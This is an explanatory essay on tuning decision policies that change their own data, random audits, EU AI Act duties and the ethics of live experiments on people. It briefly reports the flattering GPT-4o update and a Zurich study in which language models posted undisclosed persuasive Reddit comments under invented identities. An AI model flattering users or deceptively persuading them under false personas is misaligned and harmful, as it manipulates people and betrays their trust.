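
### Tax audits that also measure evasion

The American tax agency, the IRS, has long kept exploration separate from enforcement. Each year it audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and it audits other returns because they look suspicious. The random audits give an unbiased estimate, but many of the people audited did nothing wrong.

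Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population. The IRS had audited every return in it, so unlike the hiring researchers, they knew what each algorithm would have found whichever returns it chose. Each algorithm could pick 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000.

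*Adaptive Bin Sampling* sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It picks a group at random, favoring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group to audit. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting the audited returns by the inverse of that chance can estimate the average underpayment across all returns.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
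|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

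Every method except the fully random one found about the same amount of tax, with differences small enough to be due to chance. They differed in how well they estimated the average. Choosing only the most suspicious returns put the estimate off by 16%, and making a tenth of the audits random cut that bias to 6%. Adaptive Bin Sampling had almost no bias, but its estimates varied more from run to run.

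By a rough calculation that combines bias and spread, a typical estimate from the epsilon-greedy model would be off by about 10%, compared with 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. An agency that needed a single good guess might prefer the epsilon-greedy model, but it couldn't know how biased the model was without auditing everyone, and averaging the estimates over many years wouldn't reduce the bias. Henderson and colleagues think many public agencies can't accept an estimate with no guarantee against bias.

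The upper confidence bound method audited more high-income taxpayers than the purely greedy method, without finding more tax. Predictions for them are erratic, and the method gives a bonus for any uncertainty, including uncertainty that further audits won't reduce. The greedy method may also have done well partly because the mix of returns changed every year, which exposed it to new kinds of cases that a lender with a stable pool of applicants couldn't count on getting.

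An insurer could audit its denials in the same way. In the earlier example, suppose a model flags 20,000 of the 88,500 unappealed denials as doubtful. The insurer audits 500 of those and 500 of the other 68,500, and reviewers find 400 wrong in the first sample and 77 in the second. Each wrong denial counts 40 times in the first sample and 137 times in the second, which again gives a total of about 26,550. The margin of error for the unappealed denials falls slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.6. The reviewers also find 477 patients whose denials the insurer can reverse, instead of 300.

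## How should a policy be tuned when it changes its own data?

An organisation first has to decide what it wants to improve. Prediction error is the usual choice, but it is risky when predictions change outcomes. For example, a lender can reduce its error by steering borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

Suppose each flip in the coin example is a borrower and heads means default. At the stable point, 75% of borrowers with X = 1 and 25% of those with X = −1 default. At the performative optimum, the rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. The lender's loss is lower there because the risky group has become riskier and the safe group safer.

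Miller and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the average outcome always equals the model's forecast, and outcomes vary more when the forecast is higher. Every model is then stable, but the error is smallest when the model forecasts zero for everyone. If banks lent to small businesses based on such forecasts of their earnings, the most accurate model would ruin every business by forecasting that it would earn nothing.

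Kim and Perdomo (2022) contrast two objectives in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. The squared error (ŷ − y)² rewards accurate forecasts, whether the outcomes are good or bad. If y = 1 is a good outcome, such as graduating, the loss 1 − y rewards good outcomes and ignores accuracy. A school that wants more graduates needs an objective closer to the second, plus a term for the cost of helping pupils.

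An insurer could use blind random audits to estimate how many wrong denials stand and how many approvals are wrong. The table applies this to the earlier example of two groups, in which people in group B rarely appeal. It treats a wrong denial that stands as twice as harmful as a wrong approval.

| Policy | Net saving | Wrong denials left standing | Wrong approvals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
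| Deny A and B | 425 | 775 | 0 | 1,550 |
| Approve A, deny B | 825 | 475 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Deny A, approve B | −400 | 300 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Approve A and B | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The most profitable policy, approving A and denying B, is not the least harmful, whatever weight the insurer gives to wrong denials. Approving B and denying A produces the same number of wrong approvals and leaves 175 fewer wrong denials standing. It makes more people wait for an appeal, but does less harm overall as long as a delay is less harmful than a wrong denial that stands.

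Audit results and health outcomes arrive slowly, so the insurer still needs appeal and overturn rates as early warnings. If appeals from one clinic halve after a new form is introduced, the insurer should find out why. But if managers earn bonuses for lowering these rates, the rates lose their value as warnings.

### Five ways to tune

The organisation can use its chosen objective as the loss in any of the methods below. In the table, a "setting" is any number the organisation can adjust, such as a cut-off or a weight in the model.

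| Method | What the organisation must know or assume | What it can expect | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, spaced updates | Data from the current version; a weak response | A stable point | One per update until the model settles |
| Modelling the response | The shape of the response | Close to the optimum, if the shape is right | At least one more than the number of settings, for a straight-line response |
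| Following the gradient | A smooth response | The optimum, if the risk is bowl-shaped | Small variations around each new version |
| Bandit with confidence bounds | An upper limit on sensitivity | Performance that approaches the optimum over time | Many, rising steeply with the number of settings |
| Robust retraining | How wrong the data might be; a weak response | A cautious stable point | One per update until the model settles |

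### Small updates, with the old version still running

Small updates limit the damage from a mistake, and spacing them out gives people time to respond. Keeping one group on the old version helps measure the update's effect and lets the organisation switch back quickly.

Small changes, however, are hard to measure. Moving the coin's θ from 0 to 0.2 raises the share of heads by 4 percentage points, and 5,000 flips of each version would be enough to measure that increase to within about 1.8 points. Moving θ to only 0.02 raises the share by 0.4 points, and measuring that with the same relative precision would take about 100 times as many flips.

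Collecting more data before each deployment reduces the number of deployments needed. In the theory that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, an organisation that updates its model after every case needs about 100 times as many deployments, and 100 times as much data, to cut the model's expected squared distance from the stable point by a factor of 100. If it instead collects data before each deployment in proportion to the square of the deployment number, it needs only about 10 times as many deployments, but 1,000 times as much data. Either way, the coin's model ends up at 0.25, short of the optimum.

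### Estimating the response and optimising against it

Two deployments are enough to find the coin's optimum if the response is a straight line. With θ = 0, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, which is 0.2 above one-half. With θ = 0.2, it lands heads 74% of the time, or 0.24 above. The first result gives μ = 0.2. The second gives the slope:

ε = (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.2 − 0) = 0.2

If r(θ) is the response to model θ, the performative risk works out as

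PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2θ × r(θ) + θ²

Substituting r(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ gives 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.333. Retraining from the same two versions would have led to θ = 0.25.

This calculation treats both rates as exact. With 5,000 flips of each version, the estimate of ε would be 0.2 give or take 0.09, so even if μ were exactly right, the calculated optimum could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.48.

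Miller and colleagues developed this approach for models with many settings. Their procedure deploys randomly chosen models, fits a linear response to the results and uses it to calculate which model should do best. With ten settings and a tolerance of 0.01, their theory implies that a method that doesn't use the response's shape needs roughly 1,000 times as much data, ignoring constants. In a simulation of credit scoring with a very weak response, their procedure needed a few thousand samples, while the alternative had not fully converged after a million. But the basic version of their procedure deploys a new random model for every observation, which few lenders would accept.

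Another way to estimate the response is to work out what people gain from a decision and how hard it is for them to change their behaviour, as Fybish and Susnjak describe. The researchers in Kenya did something similar when they paid people to change single behaviours.

### When the response isn't a straight line

Suppose the coin's true response is

r(θ) = 0.2 + 0.3θ − 0.5θ²

This also gives 0.2 at θ = 0 and 0.24 at θ = 0.2, so the two trials give the same results as before. The organisation fits a straight line, deploys θ = 0.333 and expects a loss of 0.183.

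| θ | Why the organisation might choose it | Loss it would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | It was the second trial version | 0.1940 |
| 0.243 | Retraining leads here | 0.1908 |
| 0.255 | It is the true optimum | 0.1906 |
| 0.333 | It is the optimum for a straight line | 0.1981 |

The calculated optimum does worse than plain retraining and even the second trial version. More flips at 0 and 0.2 wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates the same kind of error by adding a squared term to the response and fitting a model without one.

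The organisation can catch the error by comparing its forecast with the results after deployment. At θ = 0.333, the straight line predicts heads 76.7% of the time, but the coin lands heads only 74.4%. Fitting a curve through all three results gives the true optimum. A decision policy with a cut-off may be harder to model because its response can jump.

### Following the slope of the risk

An organisation can also adjust its model step by step in whichever direction lowers the performative risk. The slope of that risk combines the effect of changing the model while the data stay the same with the effect of the model on the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the first effect.

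At the coin's stable point, the first part is zero, so retraining stops. The second is −2θε, or −0.1, so raising θ would still lower the loss. If the organisation moves θ by half the slope each time, θ goes from 0.25 to 0.30, 0.32 and 0.328, and eventually reaches 0.333.

One way to estimate the slope is to deploy slight variations and compare their losses, but this takes a lot of data. The losses at θ = 0.24 and θ = 0.26 differ by only 0.002, so telling them apart would take about 90,000 flips of each. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Izzo and colleagues that needs less data. It estimates how the data change from one deployment to the next, but it requires a formula for the general form of the data, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the model.

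Following the slope is sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is bowl-shaped. Otherwise the organisation may get stuck in a minor dip. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, points out that the bowl shape is hard to verify. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk has this shape if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge, and if a model halfway between two others never produces harder data than an equal mix of the data from those two. For the coin, that limit is 0.5.

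### Ruling out policies without deploying them

If the risk isn't bowl-shaped, the organisation has to search more widely. A *bandit* method repeatedly chooses which option to try next, using the results so far. Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, use the fact that data from one model can also test others. The performative risk of an untried model θ′ differs from its loss on the data from a deployed model θ by at most

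L × ε × |θ′ − θ|

As before, L limits how much the loss can change with the data. For the coin, it is 2|θ′|. Suppose the organisation has deployed θ = 0, with a loss of 0.25, and is considering θ′ = −0.3. On the existing data, the new model's loss would be 0.46. The response could change this by at most 0.036, so the loss after deployment would be at least 0.424. Because this is higher than 0.25, the organisation can rule out the new model without deploying it.

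This depends on knowing an upper limit for ε. Suppose the organisation has deployed θ = 0.25, with a loss of 0.1875, and wrongly believes that ε is at most 0.1. It would calculate that θ′ = 0.333 has a loss of at least 0.1889 and discard it, although θ′ is the optimum, with a true loss of 0.1833.

With a correct limit, the method's average shortfall from the optimum shrinks towards zero, even if the risk isn't bowl-shaped. But in the worst case, halving the shortfall takes about 8 times as many deployments when there is one setting to tune, and about 4,000 times as many when there are ten. Zhao notes that exploring the whole range of possible models is often infeasible.

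### Allowing for a wrong estimate

An organisation that doubts its estimate of the response can choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. If the coin's ε could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, this policy is θ = 0.25. Its loss is at most 0.2, while the loss at θ = 0.333 could be as high as 0.2056. If ε turns out to be 0.2, the loss at θ = 0.25 is about 0.004 higher than at θ = 0.333. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version by Xue and Sun, which considers a set of possible distribution maps around the best guess.

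Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, address a different error, which arises when the sample from each deployment is small or noisy. For each case in the sample, their method searches for a case on which the model does worse, with a penalty for distance from the original, and retrains on these harder cases. They prove that the model converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining, and they bound the distance between the stable point and the robust optimum. They tested the method on simulated credit scoring. The method doesn't replace an estimate of the response, because it still ends at a stable point.

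### When predictions act only through decisions

The problem becomes much easier if a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, through the decision it leads to. Kim and Perdomo call this *outcome performativity*. An early-warning score may get a pupil extra help, which changes her chance of graduating but not her past test results. The organisation then needs to learn only

p(x, ŷ) = the chance of a good outcome for a person with features x who receives prediction or decision ŷ

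Suppose a school tutors any pupil it labels "at risk". Pupils like Eve graduate 60% of the time without tutoring and 80% with it, while for pupils like Finn the rates are 30% and 35%.

A school that wants accurate labels will call Eve "on track", which is right 60% of the time, and Finn "at risk", which is right 65% of the time. Finn then gets the tutoring, which raises his chance of graduating by five percentage points. A school that can tutor only one of them and wants more graduates will choose Eve, whose chance rises by 20 points. Both decisions use the same four probabilities, each student's chance of graduating with and without tutoring, so the school can change its objective without collecting new data.

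Kim and Perdomo call a model that supports many objectives in this way a *performative omnipredictor*. They prove that a fairly simple one exists for any set of objectives and decision rules that are simple to compute, however complicated the true probabilities are. An organisation can learn it with ordinary machine learning, without assuming that the response is weak or linear. The guarantee can also cover outside changes in the mix of people if the organisation specifies beforehand what kinds of change to allow for.

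But the data must come from decisions made at random. If the school has always tutored pupils like Finn, it has no record of how they do without tutoring. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the organisation must record each person's features, the prediction they received and their outcome.

Outcome performativity also excludes some of the most important feedback loops. The model covers a high interest rate that causes a default and a prior authorization denial that affects a patient's health. It doesn't cover applicants who pay down their cards to raise their scores, doctors who reword later requests after a denial, or cases where tutoring one pupil takes a place from another.

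### Little testing outside simulations

Kehrenberg and colleagues found few real-world experiments in this field, partly because people respond slowly to a new policy. The main exceptions concern outcome performativity. One is the study of Wisconsin's early-warning system, which evaluated an existing system rather than deploying an optimised one. There appears to be no published case of a lender or insurer using any of these methods to find a better policy.

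For now, methods that estimate how data respond to a policy are most useful for policies with one or two settings, because estimating the response to every weight in a large neural network would be impractical. A lender could run two or three nearby cut-offs, estimate the response and predict what will happen at the next cut-off. If the prediction is wrong, the lender should keep the old policy and improve its estimate before going further.

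### Who may change the policy

Better methods won't help if the people tuning the policy earn more when it denies more. Cigna says EviCore keeps reviewers apart from the people who negotiate contracts, but whoever sets the cut-off should also be independent of the savings target. The finance department could still propose a stricter policy, but someone with no stake in the savings should decide whether the audit evidence supports it. Reviewers' pay and job security shouldn't depend on how often they agree with the model.

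The organisation should also log every version of the policy, including its model, cut-off and routing rule, along with when it was in use, who approved the change and why. For each case, it should record the policy version, the score, whether the reviewer saw the score and, if the decision was partly random, its probability. Without this log, if denials rose after someone turned a control like EviCore's "dial", an analyst might blame the doctors' requests or the reviewers.

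### The feedback-loop duty in EU law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must design them to prevent biased outputs from feeding into later inputs as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. Backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. An older version of the policy, kept ready for use, could serve as a backup.

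The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* uses a hiring assistant as its example. Such an assistant might learn from recruiters' choices of whom to interview. If recruiters mostly interview the people it recommends, it would learn little about anyone else.

High-risk uses include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the duty on feedback loops covers only systems that "continue to learn". A model that updates itself after each decision clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a model that a lender retrains and releases once a year qualifies, and a fixed model with a cut-off that staff adjust by hand probably doesn't, although both of these can produce the same loops. The wording about bias may also exclude steering that harms everyone equally. The same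 paragraph of the Act requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from their interaction with people. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness rules more generally.

The duty isn't yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for uses such as lending and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. For high-risk AI built into products, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also requires the Commission to issue guidance and a template for post-release monitoring by 2 September 2027, three months before the lending and hiring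 rules apply.

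## When is it right to experiment on the people affected?

A random audit measures a policy without changing anyone's decision. Most other ways to test a policy, such as trying a different cut-off in a few towns or approving some applicants at random, give people different decisions by chance. Some of them will be worse off as a result, and they usually don't know they are taking part.

### The case for testing

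Supporters of live experiments argue that an untested policy also exposes people to unknown effects. An insurer that changes its criteria for all its members at once doesn't ask for their consent either, and it may be wrong about what the change will do.

Their next premise, that only deliberate variation reveals those effects, is slightly too strong. A company can sometimes use variation that already exists, such as a cut-off or a difference between lenient and strict judges. But if a new rule applies to everybody from the first day, the company has no comparison group.

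If the company is going to impose one of two policies anyway, and either would be acceptable, a random trial seems to wrong nobody. It may also protect people. Suppose 100,000 patients a year have a certain condition, 2% of them suffer a serious complication, and a new rule is equally likely to prevent or cause 500 complications a year. If an insurer adopts the rule for everyone and can't see its effect, it will either prevent or cause 2,500 complications over five years. If it first tries the rule on a random 10,000 patients for a year, it risks about 50 extra complications. A trial of that size will usually detect a difference of half a percentage point, so the insurer can then drop a harmful rule or give everyone a helpful one. Over the five years, this prevents about 1,000 complications on average, compared with none for the immediate rollout.

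*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a real test in which the education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of its software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Critics condemned the test, although nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and given everyone a worse version with messages.

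Meyer (2019) went further in a talk with the same title later that year, arguing that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems and schools, often have "an ethical obligation to experiment".

### Do people object to the experiment or to the policies?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 online studies with 5,873 people to find out whether the reaction to Pearson was typical. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, and others that she would put up posters. A third group read that she would assign patients at random to one or the other and see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

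Scientific training made almost no difference. Clinicians at Geisinger, an American health system, reacted the same way, although 98% of respondents to an earlier survey there had endorsed the idea of a health system that continually learns from its own practice.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to either dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random. None of them need dislike experiments. The percentages that Meyer and colleagues published for seven scenarios fit this explanation fairly well:

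| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | A plus B | Objected to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
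| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The fourth column shows the most opposition that dislike of the two policies could explain, and only opposition to the poverty relief experiment slightly exceeds it. But this maximum assumes that nobody dislikes both policies, which favours the critics' explanation. The critics estimated the overlap from new data and found that people rated the experiments (3.48) about as highly as their less preferred policy (3.44). They did not reanalyse the scenarios about hospital infections and blood pressure drugs, where the experiment still looked unpopular, but they thought the descriptions were flawed. For example, only the director who ran the experiment appeared to be withholding a reminder that might save lives.

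In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 people to judge two policies and an experiment comparing them, using five scenarios. In four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% called the experiment inappropriate while accepting both policies. But 37% ranked it as the best of the three options, and 59% did so in a scenario about choosing between blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic.

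People's aversion to experiments also depends on the wording and setting. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found the aversion in an exact replication of an original study but not in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. The aversion seems real in a sizeable minority, but it doesn't hold for the public in general.

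### What people choose when the stakes are real

People can be more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace inefficient refrigerators. Participants chose between a letter that stressed what households would lose by not taking part, a physical reminder inside the refrigerator, and a random trial of both. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% chose the trial. In another group, asked what they would do themselves, 61% chose it.

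Next, 500 people cast a vote that could decide what happened to 200 real households. This time 72% chose the trial, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and practitioners. So people who have moral doubts about an experiment may still think the information is worth having. But the voters weren't members of the households affected, the possible harm was tiny, and some voters could later earn money by predicting the results. Patients voting on a trial that might delay their own operations could choose differently.

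### The case against

In four of their studies, Meyer and colleagues coded the reasons people gave. Of those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had told the patients or asked for their consent, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy for everyone. The researchers find this inconsistent, since the patients had no choice in either case.

People who dislike a rule that covers everyone share a grievance and can campaign against it. But in an experiment, two people with the same condition get different decisions, and the company can't give either of them a reason based on her own case, which an insurer normally owes a patient when it refuses a scan.

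The people affected may also be unable to leave. Someone who dislikes a shop's new website can go elsewhere, but a patient usually can't change insurers in the middle of treatment. In Meyer's view, an organisation with a captive audience has a duty to find out what its policies do, though such an audience is also easier to exploit.

People who bear the risk of an experiment may gain nothing from its result. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes exploration on individuals as sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of later people. Later applicants gain if a lender's trial shows that people like them repay, but a borrower who defaulted during the trial still has a damaged credit record.

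The most serious objection is that a company may run a trial to find what benefits it at the expense of the people affected. The example with 100,000 patients assumed that the insurer wanted fewer complications. If it wanted fewer appeals, it could randomly assign two versions of its appeal form and keep the one that fewer patients completed. Both forms might look harmless, but the trial would reliably find the one that was worse for patients. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar fault, because it compared how much people liked the two versions.

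Experiments can make a company better at pursuing a harmful objective and so increase the damage it does, even though the fault lies in the objective and the company could pursue it without randomising. The argument for experiments therefore holds only if the organisation measures what matters to the people affected and will act on the results.

### When software runs the experiments

These problems grow when an algorithm chooses what to try. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to such *autonomous experimentation*: respecting people's autonomy, keeping risks low, and distributing them fairly. They worry that companies are already trying these methods on a massive scale, and that the questions these methods raise concern services people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They also ask how well common safeguards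 work against the risks.

The safeguards might fail when an algorithm runs the experiment. An ethics committee can review a trial that compares two letters, but an exploring algorithm may try thousands of small variations that nobody has listed in advance. A bandit method also has no natural end date, so a company can't tell people when the experiment will be over.

The burden of experimentation can unintentionally fall on a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies a case inspired by driving directions. Suppose an app uses the optimistic method, picking the route with the shortest plausible journey time. The north bridge takes 20 minutes and the south bridge takes 22. Most users live where only the north bridge is useful, while a minority could take either.

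The majority's thousands of trips have already established how long the north bridge takes, but the app's estimate for the south bridge is still uncertain. If the uncertainty in each estimate is 10 minutes divided by the square root of the number of trips over that bridge, the app will send the minority's first 25 trips over the south bridge, which is slower, before ruling it out. Without the majority's data, both estimates would be uncertain and the app would send only about six of those 25 trips south, so the majority's use of the app makes the minority worse off.

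In other cases the majority's data help the minority, and Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve the better of the two results. But they also show that the harm nearly disappears if users' circumstances vary enough. An algorithm that never deliberately explores then does almost as well as any other, because the variety among users supplies the information that exploration would.

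### When experts don't know which option is better

Doctors face this conflict because they owe each patient the best treatment they know of. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that exploration is at odds with that duty, but that refusing to explore can also be unfair because it slows learning. In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a way to reconcile exploration with the duty, which he called *clinical equipoise*. Under this principle, a doctor may randomise patients if experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if she has a hunch of her own.

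Equipoise for a decision policy requires uncertainty about how the policy will affect the people concerned. An insurer may not know whether a longer form will save money, but if it knows the form will make care harder to get, there is no equipoise from the patient's point of view.

Uncertainty about which option is better on average may not be enough to justify an experiment either. Meyer and colleagues mention the historic trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors don't know which operation saves more lives, a woman may have strong reasons to prefer one, and only her consent makes it right to assign her one at random.

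A trial can be justified even when the experts think one option is more likely to be better. In the earlier lending example, a group with 7 repayments in 10 loans had about a 26% chance of being profitable to lend to. That is enough to justify a trial if the lender bears most of the expected loss. It would not justify giving patients a treatment that was 74% likely to be worse for them, unless they had agreed. As results come in, the uncertainty shrinks, so a trial that was fair at the start may become unfair before it ends.

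### Four ways to learn about the same decisions

Suppose an insurer randomly approves some requests that it would otherwise have denied. The patients and their doctors asked for these treatments and can still decline them, and nobody gets less than before. The insurer pays for the treatments and learns how well they work for patients it would normally turn down. It should exclude requests that its reviewers consider dangerous from the lottery. If it already believes that denying a request would be wrong, it should approve that request outright.

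A lottery is easiest to defend when there isn't enough for everyone. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in its Medicaid programme, and roughly 90,000 signed up. The state drew names at random, which was arguably the fairest way to choose, and this let researchers compare the people selected with the rest.

Randomly denying treatment to patients who meet the criteria could give the insurer the same kind of comparison, but it takes away something they are entitled to. If doctors doubt that the treatment works, they can run a clinical trial with volunteers. Whether an experiment gives patients something or takes it away depends on the starting point. An insurer could tighten its criteria in January, then approve half of the newly excluded patients at random and present this as giving them extra treatment. To prevent this, the experiment has to be judged against what patients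 were entitled to before anyone planned it.

A random loan can hurt the person who gets it. In the earlier simulation of credit scores, a loan raised a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment was above two-thirds, but the bank needed 80% to break even. Between those figures, a random approval helps the average borrower, and the bank bears the expected loss. Below two-thirds, the average borrower loses too, so the bank would be gaining information partly by harming its customers. It could reduce the harm by making the first loan small or by not reporting a default to the credit bureaus.

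Auditing a random sample of past denials is the mildest option, but it still creates duties to patients. If the insurer in the earlier example left in place the 300 wrong denials that its reviewers found, it would be knowingly withholding care. Reversing them wouldn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the original decisions. The insurer would also know that it had wrongly denied about 26,000 other patients. It wouldn't know which ones, so it would have a strong reason to reopen similar cases.

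### Facebook's emotion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users in an experiment it ran with scientists at Cornell University. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* calls the experiment "now-infamous". Facebook hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, and the researchers counted the emotional words in what users then wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

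The 2014 paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook ran the experiment and the Cornell researchers worked only with the results. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but did not retract the paper. That October, Facebook announced stricter internal review of research on sensitive subjects.

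Defenders of the Facebook study made the standard argument for testing, that the company's algorithm was already deciding which posts people saw and nobody had measured the emotional effects. The study's effects turned out to be tiny, but Facebook couldn't have known that beforehand, and it had no way to tell whether any of the 700,000 users in the study were already depressed. It could have told users that a study was under way and let them leave.

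### AI persuaders on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The invented commenters included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, another model guessed each user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had consented.

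A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

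The argument for testing two acceptable policies doesn't apply to this study. Almost nobody would accept a forum on which every member argued with fictitious rape survivors, so assigning people to such conversations at random can't be acceptable either. The researchers wanted to know how dangerous AI persuasion is, which is a good reason to do research. But they could have recruited volunteers who knew that some of their opponents might be machines, although the setting would have been less natural.

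### The American research rule

In the United States, the main protection is the Common Rule, a regulation that generally requires an ethics board's review and participants' consent. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A lender that tests two cut-offs with its own money, to improve its own policy, falls outside the rule on both counts. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals' "quality improvement" projects often do too. According to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, companies conduct most of their studies without the kind of consent academic research typically requires.

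Even where the rule applies, a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without a waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.

The rule also exempts many government experiments on people who receive benefits. Section 46.104(d)(5) covers projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves to study or improve a public benefit or service programme, including changes to how people obtain benefits and how the programme pays for services. The agency must list the project publicly before it starts. The exemption expressly includes waivers under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, the law under which CMS runs pilots such as WISeR.

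In 1976 a federal court ruled that Georgia's trial of small charges for Medicaid patients needed an ethics board's review. The federal health department exempted trials of public benefit programmes from this requirement in 1983, mainly because it thought such reviews duplicated checks that officials already made. Governments change benefits all the time without asking each recipient, so requiring consent only for trials might push agencies to make changes without testing them. But recipients depend on these programmes and can't leave them, and the officials who approve a trial may also want the savings. The exemption removes the requirement for independent review in the circumstances where it would be most useful.

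### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is stricter about consent but covers a narrower set of experiments. Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, on real people before putting the systems on the market. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority, and the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once by six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

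Article 61 requires participants' informed consent in advance. The developer must explain the test's purpose, its length, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their data deleted. There is an exception for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible, but a test run under this exception must not harm the people involved.

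These rules would prohibit secret trials of an unreleased hiring tool, but they leave a large gap. Article 60 doesn't cover a lender that uses a system already on the market to try a new cut-off on a tenth of its applicants, although those applicants face the same risk. Reversing a decision also can't repair every mistake. If a test version rejects a candidate and the employer hires someone else, the job is no longer available.

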